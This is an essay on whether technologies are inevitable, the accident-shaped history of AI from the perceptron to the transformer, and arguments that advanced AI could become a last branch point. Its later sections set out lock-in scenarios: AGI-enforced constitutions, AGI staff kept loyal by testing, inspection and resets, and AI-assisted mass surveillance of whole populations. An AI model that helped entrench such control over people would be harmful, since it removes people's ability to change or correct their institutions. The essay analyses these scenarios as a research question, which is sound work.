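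- **New technologies appear soon after their prerequisites.** Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for making aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues make a similar claim about the computing power behind GPT-4.
- **Isolated societies arrive at the same technologies.** The Aztecs and the Spanish are the main example.
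- **Bans fail when a technology gives a large advantage and has no substitute.** Governments could restrict nuclear power because people had coal and gas, but several countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else was nearly as powerful.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that companies will eventually build machines that replace human workers completely. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They think nobody can prevent this, so people can only choose whether to speed it up or wait for others to do it. The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't make it wrong.

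### Prerequisites without dates

The premise that technologies have prerequisites is the safest of the four, and it implies the least. In the magazine Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes building a "historical tech tree", a chart of more than 1,550 technologies with over 1,700 connections running from earlier technologies to later ones.

A technology can appear long after people seem to have everything they need to make it. Craftsmen in the Middle East learned to blow glass about 2,000 years ago, and Egyptians had used water clocks well before that. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks in Europe. Hourglasses may have needed something else that nobody has identified, or perhaps water clocks were good enough. In either case, knowing about blown glass would not have helped anyone predict when hourglasses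 would appear.

Prerequisites also leave the order of inventions largely open. Suppose two fields each have ten inventions, and each invention requires the previous one in its own field. The order within each field is fixed, but there are still 184,756 ways to arrange all 20. Drago makes this point about computer security. Both attackers and defenders need computer networks before they can develop their tools, but this prerequisite doesn't force the attackers' tools to come first.

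Some connections on the chart link a technology to an earlier one that inspired it but was not necessary for it. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of the Colt revolver for a camera that photographed Venus crossing the sun. Janssen's camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's film camera. Somebody could presumably have invented a film camera without knowing about revolvers. The chart also includes only technologies that people invented, so it cannot show how many others were possible. Fortier-Dubois accepts that nobody can use it to predict the next big technology.

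Drago's examples also count against the premise that technologies appear promptly once their prerequisites exist. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Roman builders had an exceptionally durable concrete that later builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years. A defender of Barnett and colleagues could say that later societies lacked some necessary skill or demand, but the premise is untestable if any long gap can count as evidence of a missing prerequisite.

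### Whether people can refuse a technology

Barnett and colleagues' best-supported claim is that bans fail when the stakes are high. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years. Human cloning is an awkward exception, which they attribute to the decades or centuries its benefits would take to arrive.

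Drago objects that this makes the claim unfalsifiable, because its proponents can say that any technology a country develops offered a decisive advantage and that any technology nobody develops did not. They could answer him by stating in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be to count as decisive. Without such a threshold, the cloning example protects the theory from counterevidence more than it tests it.

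Drago also argues that people can change which substitutes are available. Governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it became much cheaper. This example shows that the lack of a substitute may be temporary, and that deliberate spending can end it. It does not directly contradict Barnett and colleagues, who already accept that people can choose between technologies with similar uses. Drago hopes that investment in AI that helps workers could similarly make it a viable alternative to AI that replaces them.

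Another objection is that failed bans reflect how badly countries have coordinated in the past, and that a better organised civilisation could decide which technologies to pursue. This is possible, but critics would need to explain how countries could agree on this and keep to the agreement while each stood to gain by breaking it.

Delays can also matter more than Barnett and colleagues allow. China kept the secret of silk-making from the West for centuries, even though foreigners could have made fortunes from it. The secret eventually got out, as they would predict, but by then many generations had lived without it.

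Other critics accept much of the evidence about technology but deny that it determines the future of civilisation. They point out that a few people sometimes have enormous influence, and cite Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983. This is an objection to the further assumption that civilisation will carry on undisturbed while people work through the possible inventions. It does not refute any of the four premises, since a nuclear war would not have changed which inventions require which others.

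### Would another science have found the same things?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about science. Ian Hacking called people "contingentists" if they think that science could have been just as successful with quite different results, and called their opponents "inevitabilists". Joseph Martin (2013) describes the main positions in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* The contingentist Andrew Pickering holds that physics could have succeeded equally well without quarks, the particles that physicists now think make up protons and neutrons. The physicist Sheldon Glashow, an inevitabilist, expects intelligent aliens to discover the same laws of physics as humans.

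Hacking's view lies between these views. Which questions scientists ask depends on their history and culture, but once they ask a question about nature that has a definite answer, they have much less freedom over what that answer is. Cold War mathematics fits this view well. Soviet and American mathematicians worked on different problems, but the Americans could use the Soviet results after the separation ended.

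Martin argues against placing these positions on a single scale, because they concern different things. James Cushing, for example, thinks physicists could have adopted David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics instead of Niels Bohr's. The two interpretations make the same predictions, so this would have changed how physicists understand the world but not their experimental results. Similarly, someone can believe that the telephone was inevitable but the typewriter's layout was not.

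Ian James Kidd (2015), in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, doubts that anyone could ever know that a scientific result was inevitable. If physicists were bound to discover quarks given the right questions, instruments and institutions, we still have to ask whether those were inevitable. Adding more conditions makes the claim safer but eventually trivial. It would be trivial, for example, to say that wheeled transport is inevitable in any society with carts, draught animals, level roads and a reason to use them.

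Inevitabilists sometimes challenge their opponents to describe the alternative science that could have developed. Kidd considers this unfair, because building a different physics would take a large community of scientists many years. The challenge is more reasonable in technology, where people can sometimes meet it by pointing to alternatives already in use. Canada runs heavy-water reactors, and India runs trains on a gauge wider than Stephenson's.

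Kidd concludes that we should all be contingentists of some kind, but this seems hasty. If nobody knows enough to call a result inevitable, it is also hard to know that it was contingent. Evidence such as repeated discovery can still make one view more probable than the other, even if it can't prove either.

### Views of history behind views of AI

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many tasks) are often disagreements about history. Fisher and Severini divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect such AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict, and the long-run pattern of technological progress.

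The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually stops improving quickly, but believes that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Measurements of computer chips can support his claim about one technology taking over from another, but they cannot establish that the universe has a direction.

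People have long drawn such curves. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that the curve of progress would become practically vertical by 2025 at the latest. Adams was right to expect far more change, but the law he inferred from coal had little to do with how people later developed computers.

Some people expect AI to transform society without thinking this is inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, predicts it on the condition that current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. New evidence about what AI systems can do is directly relevant to a forecast like his, but much less relevant to whether a different history would have led to the same systems.

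Fisher and Severini also point out that believing a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. A company that thinks a rival will certainly build a powerful technology has a reason to build it first. If several companies reason this way, the technology may arrive sooner than if they had doubted one another's success. Their shared belief would then be part of the cause, so it would not be independent evidence that the technology was inevitable.

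### What convergence supports

The evidence for convergence is strongest for broad kinds of technology that many people want and know how to look for. If history were rerun from 1870, somebody would almost certainly find a way to send speech along a wire. Farming would probably reappear if history were rerun from the end of the last ice age, because people took it up independently in several places.

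Convergence is much weaker evidence that the dates of inventions were inevitable. Bell and Gray filed for the telephone within hours of each other, but botanists rediscovered Mendel's laws 35 years after he found them, and writing appeared in Mesopotamia millennia before it appeared in Mexico. Most of the close cases involve inventors who read the same journals and could buy the same parts.

Independent invention is even weaker evidence about who makes a technology and what they do with it. Chinese printers had movable type about 400 years before Johannes Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters where a European printer needed a few dozen letters, and the effects on the two societies were very different. In the early fifteenth century China also sent large fleets as far as East Africa, then stopped, and European ships later linked the oceans. Several countries have built nuclear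 weapons, as Barnett and colleagues emphasise, but nobody has used one in war since 1945.

For AI, this evidence supports the prediction that people somewhere would eventually have built machines that can do much of human work. Barnett and colleagues also claim that people can only hurry these machines or wait for them. To show that, they would have to show that it makes little difference who builds the machines, when they build them and what they allow the machines to do. The Aztec and telephone examples provide no evidence of that.

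## The history of AI: which parts hung on accidents

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of settings called weights. Most researchers once expected a different approach to succeed. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, they mainly worked on symbolic AI, in which people write facts and rules for a computer to reason with.

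One could argue from this history, in four steps, that accidents shaped machine intelligence. First, neural networks won partly because of events unrelated to their merits. Second, winning attracted money, software, chips and people, which made them stronger. Third, switching to anything else therefore gets harder each year. Fourth, another approach would have led to a different kind of machine intelligence, or to machine intelligence at a very different time. The conclusion depends on all four claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

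### The perceptron

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network. It gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. After a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusts the weights.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons cannot do. For example, a perceptron cannot answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on and no otherwise. When neither is on, the total is zero, so the threshold must be at least zero for the answer to be no. Each weight must be above the threshold, so that either input alone produces a yes. But then the sum of the two weights is also above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

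A network with a second layer can solve this problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and a final unit turns on only if the first unit is on and the second is off. Nobody had a good method for training such networks at the time, and Minsky and Papert thought they were unpromising but did not prove it.

Other researchers nevertheless treated the book as a refutation of neural networks in general. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) argues that this conclusion did not follow from the mathematics. One of Rosenblatt's collaborators replied in 1970 that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored, but the reply had little effect. By 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, counted the lack of a serious competitor as evidence for their own approach.

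Olazaran attributes the outcome partly to funding and hardware. Symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had funding from ARPA, the US military's research agency, and dominated access to computers. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 perceptron, by contrast, stored each weight in a motor-driven dial, and digital computers soon became so much cheaper and faster that such machines looked obsolete.

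Olazaran's method makes this conclusion somewhat predictable, though, because it treats a theory's technical superiority as a result of winning a scientific controversy, which means superiority cannot explain the win. A historian who starts from that assumption is unlikely to find that technical merit decided the controversy.

It is also hard to trace the decline of neural network research to a single accident. Minsky and Papert spent years deliberately attacking the field, which was already in crisis by the mid-1960s. Rosenblatt, its best-known advocate, died in a boating accident in 1971, aged 43, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. By then the field had already lost most of its support.

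Continued support would not have made computers cheap, though it might have produced better algorithms sooner. If the price of computing halves every two years, a network that researchers could just afford to train in 2012 would have cost about 1,000 times as much in 1992 and a million times as much in 1972. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly argues that, for neural networks to succeed 20 years early, engineers could have built special circuit boards, but the amount of silicon would probably have made the boards unaffordable.

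### Chips built for video games

Most of the algorithms needed for deep networks existed long before suitable hardware did. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) notes that researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to train a network with several layers, in 1963 and had reinvented it twice by 1988. Training a deep network means multiplying large tables of numbers, work that many small processors can share. Ordinary processors were poorly suited to it because they handled one instruction at a time.

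Several companies and laboratories built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but mostly for symbolic AI, and they sold too few to survive. Thinking Machines, which made the best known of these computers, went bankrupt after its military funding ran out.

Video games created a mass market for graphics chips, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once to draw a picture. In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

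Hooker calls this a "hardware fluke", and it was one in the sense that people who bought graphics chips to play games were not trying to advance AI. But several teams had the idea of using the chips for neural networks (Hooker cites examples from 2004, 2006 and 2010), so it did not depend on one person's insight. Google's cat recogniser also shows that a company could train a fairly large network without GPUs in 2012, at a much higher price. Without video games, neural networks would probably have succeeded later, and rich companies might have had them to themselves for longer.

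The survival of any one chipmaker was much less certain. Nvidia, whose GPUs became the standard hardware for neural networks, nearly failed in the 1990s after an unsuccessful project for the games company Sega. According to Jiji Press' *Nvidia CEO Thanks Sega for Help during Past Crisis*, Sega's Shoichiro Irimajiri gave Nvidia about $5 million anyway. At an event to thank Sega, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would otherwise be out of business. Even if he is right, other companies also made graphics chips. But a rival might have taken longer to release software like CUDA, which Nvidia announced in 2006 and which made it easier to use its chips for purposes other than graphics.

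### The hardware lottery

Hooker says that an idea has won the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The oldest example is the general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He had trouble making its parts precisely enough and died in 1871 without completing it. Engineers rediscovered the main ideas about a century after he designed it, when they could use vacuum tubes developed for radio and radar.

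Software can have a similar effect. Symbolic researchers used LISP and Prolog, programming languages well suited to logic, and most AI students had to master at least one. Neural networks were awkward to write in either. Hooker finds no clearly suitable alternative before Matlab in 1992, and good software for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

Babbage's computer and neural networks both succeeded in the end, so they are evidence that hardware can delay an idea. An idea that lost for good would be better evidence that hardware can change the outcome, but it would be hard to recognise. Hooker's best candidate is the capsule network, a 2017 image-recognition design intended to cope better with objects seen from different angles. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Hooker claims only that it has become expensive to find out whether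 they would have been better.

The word "lottery" also makes the match between neural networks and chips sound more random than it was. In the 2000s, chipmakers began putting several processors on each chip because they could not keep raising the speed of a single one. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) attributes this change to physical constraints. So computing was becoming more parallel even without video games, and an approach that could use parallel hardware was likely to benefit eventually.

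Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks the hardware lottery speeds up research on ideas that suit current chips, as it did for neural networks, but may hold back ideas that do not. One idea it may have held back is text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly revises a whole passage instead of writing it from beginning to end.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

*Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, published by Understanding AI, describes how neural networks still looked like a backwater in 2008 to its writer, then a student at Princeton. In the same building, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was working on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far".

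*In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) traces ImageNet to a conversation between neighbours. When Li arrived in January 2007, Princeton gave her an office next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who worked on WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet.

Li could easily have had a different neighbour, but WordNet was freely available, and researchers had known for years that they needed shared data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) dates this recognition to the late 1980s, when a graduate student, David Aha, began to collect datasets that anyone could download. Somebody else would probably have assembled a very large set of labelled images, though perhaps several years later.

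Teams competed each year to classify pictures from ImageNet. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on GPUs. A program could make five guesses about each picture. *The AlexNet Moment* reports that all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with about 26 per cent for conventional methods.

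A computer vision researcher writing in Communications of the ACM recalls being sceptical of neural networks and telling Hinton that only results on the field's own real-world data would change people's minds. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson suggests that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, researchers might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, and might still not have accepted them.

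The second possibility seems unlikely. By 2012, several laboratories had already shown, without ImageNet, that neural networks improved speech recognition. AlexNet also made about 40% fewer errors than its rivals, so this was not a close contest of the kind luck tends to decide in Arthur's model. Accidents plausibly affected when the chips and the photographs became available, but once researchers had both, neural networks probably won on their merits.

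### A design that suited the chips

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is a better example of a design that won because it suited the available hardware. Earlier neural networks for language, called recurrent networks, read a text one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the previous one. A transformer uses an operation called attention to compare every word in a passage with every other word, and during training it can process all the words at once.

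Attention compares every word in a passage with every other, so 1,000 words require about a million comparisons and 2,000 words require about four million. Most of this arithmetic is multiplying tables of numbers, which GPUs do very quickly. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), which promotes a rival design, calls the transformer the "ultimate winner of the GPU era" and argues that parallel computing hides the transformer's inefficiency. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues more cautiously that a design which trains efficiently on existing chips attracts better tools and more investment until its dominance looks inevitable, but that this does not prove the alternatives were better.

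The transformer's designers valued its speed on existing chips. That speed looks like luck only over a longer history, because the chips had developed as they did partly to draw video games. The designers were also trying to improve machine translation, but *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes how other researchers later used transformers for images, speech and the structure of proteins. The transformer's wider success is therefore an accident in Paul David's sense, like that of the light-water reactor.

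### What winning brought

There is good evidence that success strengthened the position of neural networks. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that leading researchers founded a conference dedicated to neural networks in 2013, the year after AlexNet. Google then designed its own chip, the TPU. According to Yazdanbakhsh, it did 30 to 80 times as much neural network work per watt as other hardware.

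Any approach that cannot use specialised chips has a large handicap. If the efficiency of ordinary processors doubled every two years, they would take about ten years to make up a 30-fold disadvantage and almost 13 to make up an 80-fold one. By then the specialised chips would also have improved.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare programs, also favoured neural networks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits the US military's research agency, by then called DARPA, with making shared tests the norm and so helping move the field from symbolic AI to machine learning. The same agency had earlier funded much of symbolic AI, so a few officials' ideas about how to judge research may have mattered a great deal in both periods.

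*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises an argument by Koch and Peterson, who note that several rival methods faded quickly around 2014. They partly blame tests that reward accuracy above everything else. Making a neural network bigger reliably makes it more accurate, so someone who needs a record score to publish a paper has good reason to use one. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes this as a positive feedback loop between benchmarks and the models that do well on them.

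*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites work on a "benchmark lottery", in which a method's rank depends more on the test set than on the method. Luck in the choice of test could plausibly decide between two similar neural networks, but it doesn't explain well why neural networks beat every other approach, since they also came to dominate tests of speech and language.

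None of this research separates the effects of feedback from those of merit, because rival methods would also have faded if they had been worse. Winning could still have made neural networks stronger even if they were the right choice.

### What it costs to leave

The claim that switching becomes more expensive every year is harder to support. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new generation of chips cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop. Chipmakers therefore want to be sure that an idea will still be popular when the chip is ready. As Yazdanbakhsh points out, algorithms can change within weeks or months, so researchers may have to demonstrate a new idea's value on chips designed for competing ideas.

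Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, adapts Hooker's idea to a "software engineering lottery", in which existing skills, code and tools influence which AI systems for writing software succeed. Schieferdecker also warns of "software production lock-in". If a company used one supplier's AI to write its programs, and designed its tests, instructions and records around that AI, changing supplier would mean rebuilding much of the way it produces software, as well as replacing the software it already has.

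AI companies can still switch chip suppliers. In December 2026 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. This is evidence that the industry does not depend completely on Nvidia. But moving a finished model to new chips is easier than moving the training process, and DeepSeek kept the same approach, since Huawei's chips also specialise in the arithmetic that neural networks need.

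Researchers have also developed alternatives to the transformer. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, a language model design from 2023, does not use attention. In 2024, AI21 Labs combined Mamba with transformer layers in a model called Jamba. Gu and Dao wrote Mamba's central routine for GPUs. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* describes another alternative to the transformer that also trains efficiently on GPUs.

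Spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as brain cells do, have fared much worse. Researchers have proposed them since the 1990s, and in principle they use far less energy. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that they have been neglected largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware. The transformer therefore seems fairly easy to replace with something that suits the same chips, but much harder to replace with something that needs different ones.

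Even so, the cost of switching to a new approach may be falling relative to what companies can spend. A chip that costs $80 million is far beyond most university laboratories but affordable for a company that spends billions on computing. AI is also making software cheaper to write, as Schieferdecker notes, which should make it cheaper to rewrite tools when switching. Nobody seems to have measured whether the overall cost is rising.

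Symbolic AI is the main precedent, and its lock-in was temporary. Its researchers had the money, computers, programming languages and students. Olazaran estimates that supporters of neural networks needed about 20 years to reopen the argument, and they needed even longer to win it. Symbolic AI's dominance was metastable, and it ended when hardware and data changed.

### Whether another approach would have led elsewhere

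Barnett and colleagues argue that people will develop much the same technologies whatever they choose, and they apply this view to the recent history of AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 but trained it in 2022, which on this estimate was only two years after the computing power, its main prerequisite, became available.

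They do not show the calculation, and the date could change with how much of the world's computing power one company could realistically have bought. A more basic problem is that Nvidia's revenue came partly from the success of neural networks. If researchers had ignored AlexNet, Nvidia would have sold fewer chips to data centres, and the computing power for GPT-4 would have taken longer to accumulate. GPT-4 could therefore have followed quickly once the computing power existed, even if the date when that happened depended on accidents.

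Today's leading AI laboratories are close in capability. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of AI models. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. If any one of these companies had closed in 2025, it seems very unlikely that AI progress would have been set back by more than a few months.

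But these companies are much less independent of each other than the Aztecs and the Spanish were. They read the same papers, hire one another's staff, train on much of the same public text and buy chips from a small number of manufacturers. They also started from the same published design, the transformer. Their similarity is good evidence that AI no longer depends on any one company, but almost no evidence about what they would have built if nobody had invented the transformer.

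The human brain shows that intelligence can take another form. Hooker points out that it has about 85 billion neurons but uses about as much power as an electric shaver, and that it seems to learn through many local changes instead of one global calculation. In 1998 Randall O'Reilly listed six features that a biologically realistic network should have. The artificial networks of the time had two of them, and Fishman and Hancox-Li judged in 2022 that later networks had not come much closer.

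The brain shows that a different kind of machine intelligence is possible, but not that people would have built it. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to develop brains and could not use silicon chips. In most versions of history, engineers would have had fast digital computers long before they understood the brain well enough to copy it.

### Do different designs learn the same things?

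The choice between neural network designs matters less if different designs end up working in much the same way inside. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola examined this possibility in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, and similar items get similar lists. The researchers checked whether the items with the most similar lists in one network also had the most similar lists in another.

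Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models that differed in design, training data and training task. The more capable models agreed with one another more than the weaker ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image models, even though they had learned from words alone. They suggest that networks converge because they are all modelling the same world.

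The agreement between language and image models was still low, reaching only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was far above chance, but it would mean that fewer than two of the ten items one model ranks as most similar to a given picture are also in the other model's top ten.

Shared data could also explain part of the result. People choose which photographs to take and what to write about them, so models that learn from the internet learn from the same human choices. All 78 image models were neural networks, so the study is moderate evidence that replacing one network design with another would not have changed much. It doesn't show how a successful symbolic system would have represented the world, because nobody has one to compare.

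Two systems can also organise their knowledge similarly but use it differently. A model that recognises a request for help with a crime may refuse or comply, depending on how its makers trained it.

### Timing, route and destination in AI

Accidents probably had a real effect on when AI arrived. Suppose that without the transformer, researchers would have needed ten times as much computing power to reach the same ability. If the price of computing halved every two years, they would have reached it just under seven years later. If they had needed 1,000 times as much, the delay would have been about 20 years. Growing budgets would have shortened both delays, and another good design might have appeared in the meantime.

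The route AI took depended even more on accidents. Different decisions at ARPA could have kept more people working on neural networks in the 1970s. With different chips, researchers might have kept using recurrent networks or developed spiking ones. In either case, different researchers would have had careers and different companies would have grown rich.

There is much less evidence that accidents changed where AI was heading, if that means machines that can do most human intellectual work. Symbolic AI was the main approach for about two decades and produced some commercially useful programs, but it never came close to neural networks at recognising speech or photographs. If its supporters had kept control for another decade, the result would probably have been a delay. Backpropagation also kept reappearing after people neglected it, so it would have been hard to lose for good.

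As with Edison's lamp, the outcome looks more contingent when it is described more narrowly. A transformer that learned from the public internet, for example, could easily never have existed. Whether this matters depends on how else the machines would have differed.

### Who builds the machines, and how carefully

Even if similar machines were bound to appear, accidents could still affect who controls them and how safe they are. This may be where chance has the most influence today. When several companies are within weeks of one another, the technology looks more inevitable, but a resignation, a failed training run or a delayed delivery of chips could decide which one leads.

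The route can also affect safety. People can read a symbolic system's rules if there are not too many, but a neural network's weights are very hard to interpret. Fishman and Hancox-Li list opacity and the concentration of power among the risks of relying on a single approach. Specialised chips probably concentrate power further, because few organisations can afford enough of them. It is unclear whether a symbolic system as capable as today's models would have been much easier to understand, since it might have needed billions of rules.

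*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that choices about design, data, training and openness affect the properties and risks of later systems. It does not measure how long these effects last, and many of the choices look reversible, since a company can retrain a model or hire more safety researchers. But a company cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, even if it later discovers that the model is dangerous, because anyone can keep a copy.

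## Arguments that advanced AI will be a last branch point

Most accidents in the history of technology have either faded or had effects that people could still change with effort. Several writers think the effects of accidents around the arrival of advanced AI could last much longer, because AI may give people the means to stop change. In *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in the critical review *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, MacAskill compares early Chinese philosophy to molten glass that could take many shapes. By the Song dynasty the glass had set, and ideas were much harder to change. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a molten period.

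If advanced AI will be a last branch point, a small event in the next few decades could matter more than a similar event in 1900 or 2200. That depends on whether anyone could make a set of values or a form of government last, and on whether chance would influence which one lasted.

### Why regimes have ended so far

Many rulers have wanted to keep their societies unchanged forever. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists reasons why societies changed anyway. Rulers died, and new generations grew up with other views. Governments could not monitor everything in their territory, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Elected governments mostly wanted to improve society, not freeze it. Other states attacked. Karnofsky argues that technology could remove all of these sources of change except perhaps attacks by other states.

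It is unclear how much each one mattered. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing, so abolishing old age might do little by itself. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years.

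### How AI could preserve an institution's goals

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The feature does not have to stay the same. If settlers left for distant stars in many directions and nobody could ever coordinate them again, the lack of a common government would be locked in, even though each colony might keep changing.

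This definition also covers rulers who could abandon their ideology but never will. As Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, its drawback is that lock-in includes both a rash decision to impose one person's opinions and a thoughtful society's settled view that it has little reason to revise.

They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their main claim is that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not argue that anyone is likely to build one.

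Such an institution would need an accurate record of its goals. A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors thought, so later judges have to guess. A stored AI mind could answer questions about cases that nobody foresaw, and digital copies are easy to protect from corruption. If each of 11 copies has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, independently of the others, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in two billion, and the institution can repair the bad copies from the good ones. Keeping the copies on several continents would prevent any single earthquake from destroying them all.

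The institution would also need staff who stayed loyal. Soldiers and officials have their own ambitions, and many governments have fallen when their forces turned against them. AGI systems could do all the essential work instead. The institution could test them in simulated crises, inspect their internal computations and regularly reset them to an earlier, trusted state. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them discuss the answer.

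Finnveden and colleagues argue that the institution could survive its enemies, assuming it already dominates the world militarily and economically. It could then watch everybody if it had to. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Using that much computing to watch each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output, but the price of computing has fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. Much less surveillance might also be enough, since the institution would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising rival forces or leaving for space without permission.

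Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing the goals and defending the institution than about keeping AI systems loyal. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it didn't encounter aliens.

### MacAskill's three conditions

MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, uses this argument against the view that everything people do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will eventually wash out. He looks for events whose effects meet three conditions:

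- The effects could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
- They can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation.
- They predictably change how good or bad we should expect the future to be, even in the very long run.

Few past events seem to meet the second condition, but MacAskill does not think this tells us much about the future. A ball on a roulette wheel moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. He expects history to settle in a similar way, because new technologies could give people more control over the future and other developments could remove the surprises that upset earlier plans.

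MacAskill's main example of greater control is an AGI-enforced constitution. The world's dominant power would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and build its police and military robots to obey it. It would also store copies of the original AGI and periodically reload them to check that later versions had stayed faithful. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify how the other's machines worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that a country could irrevocably commit itself to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliating would also hurt its own people.

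People might also keep control by living indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and putting a copy in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the army. Rulers could instead design their successors. If they could choose what new AI systems and perhaps new children wanted, they would not have to spy on their subjects, because their subjects would never wish to rebel.

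Designing the next generation could entrench a society's values even without a dictator. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new people forming their own views, much as Max Planck thought scientific progress did. The study of star scientists by Azoulay and colleagues supports this idea somewhat, at least for science, because outsiders entered a star's subfield after the star died. People might also edit their own minds. A believer could choose to change theirs so that no evidence could shake their faith, and others might make similar changes under social pressure.

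Some developments that would reduce surprises are technological. Inventions have often overthrown an existing order, but they would stop doing so if people had discovered nearly everything there was to discover. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for natural disasters. A world government would have no outside competitors.

Even without a world government, the balance of power might stop changing if territory became much easier to defend than to conquer. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space. Whoever claimed a star system first could keep it indefinitely, so it would matter a great deal whether countries divided the stars by auction, treaty or race. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours.

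### Lock-in escape velocity

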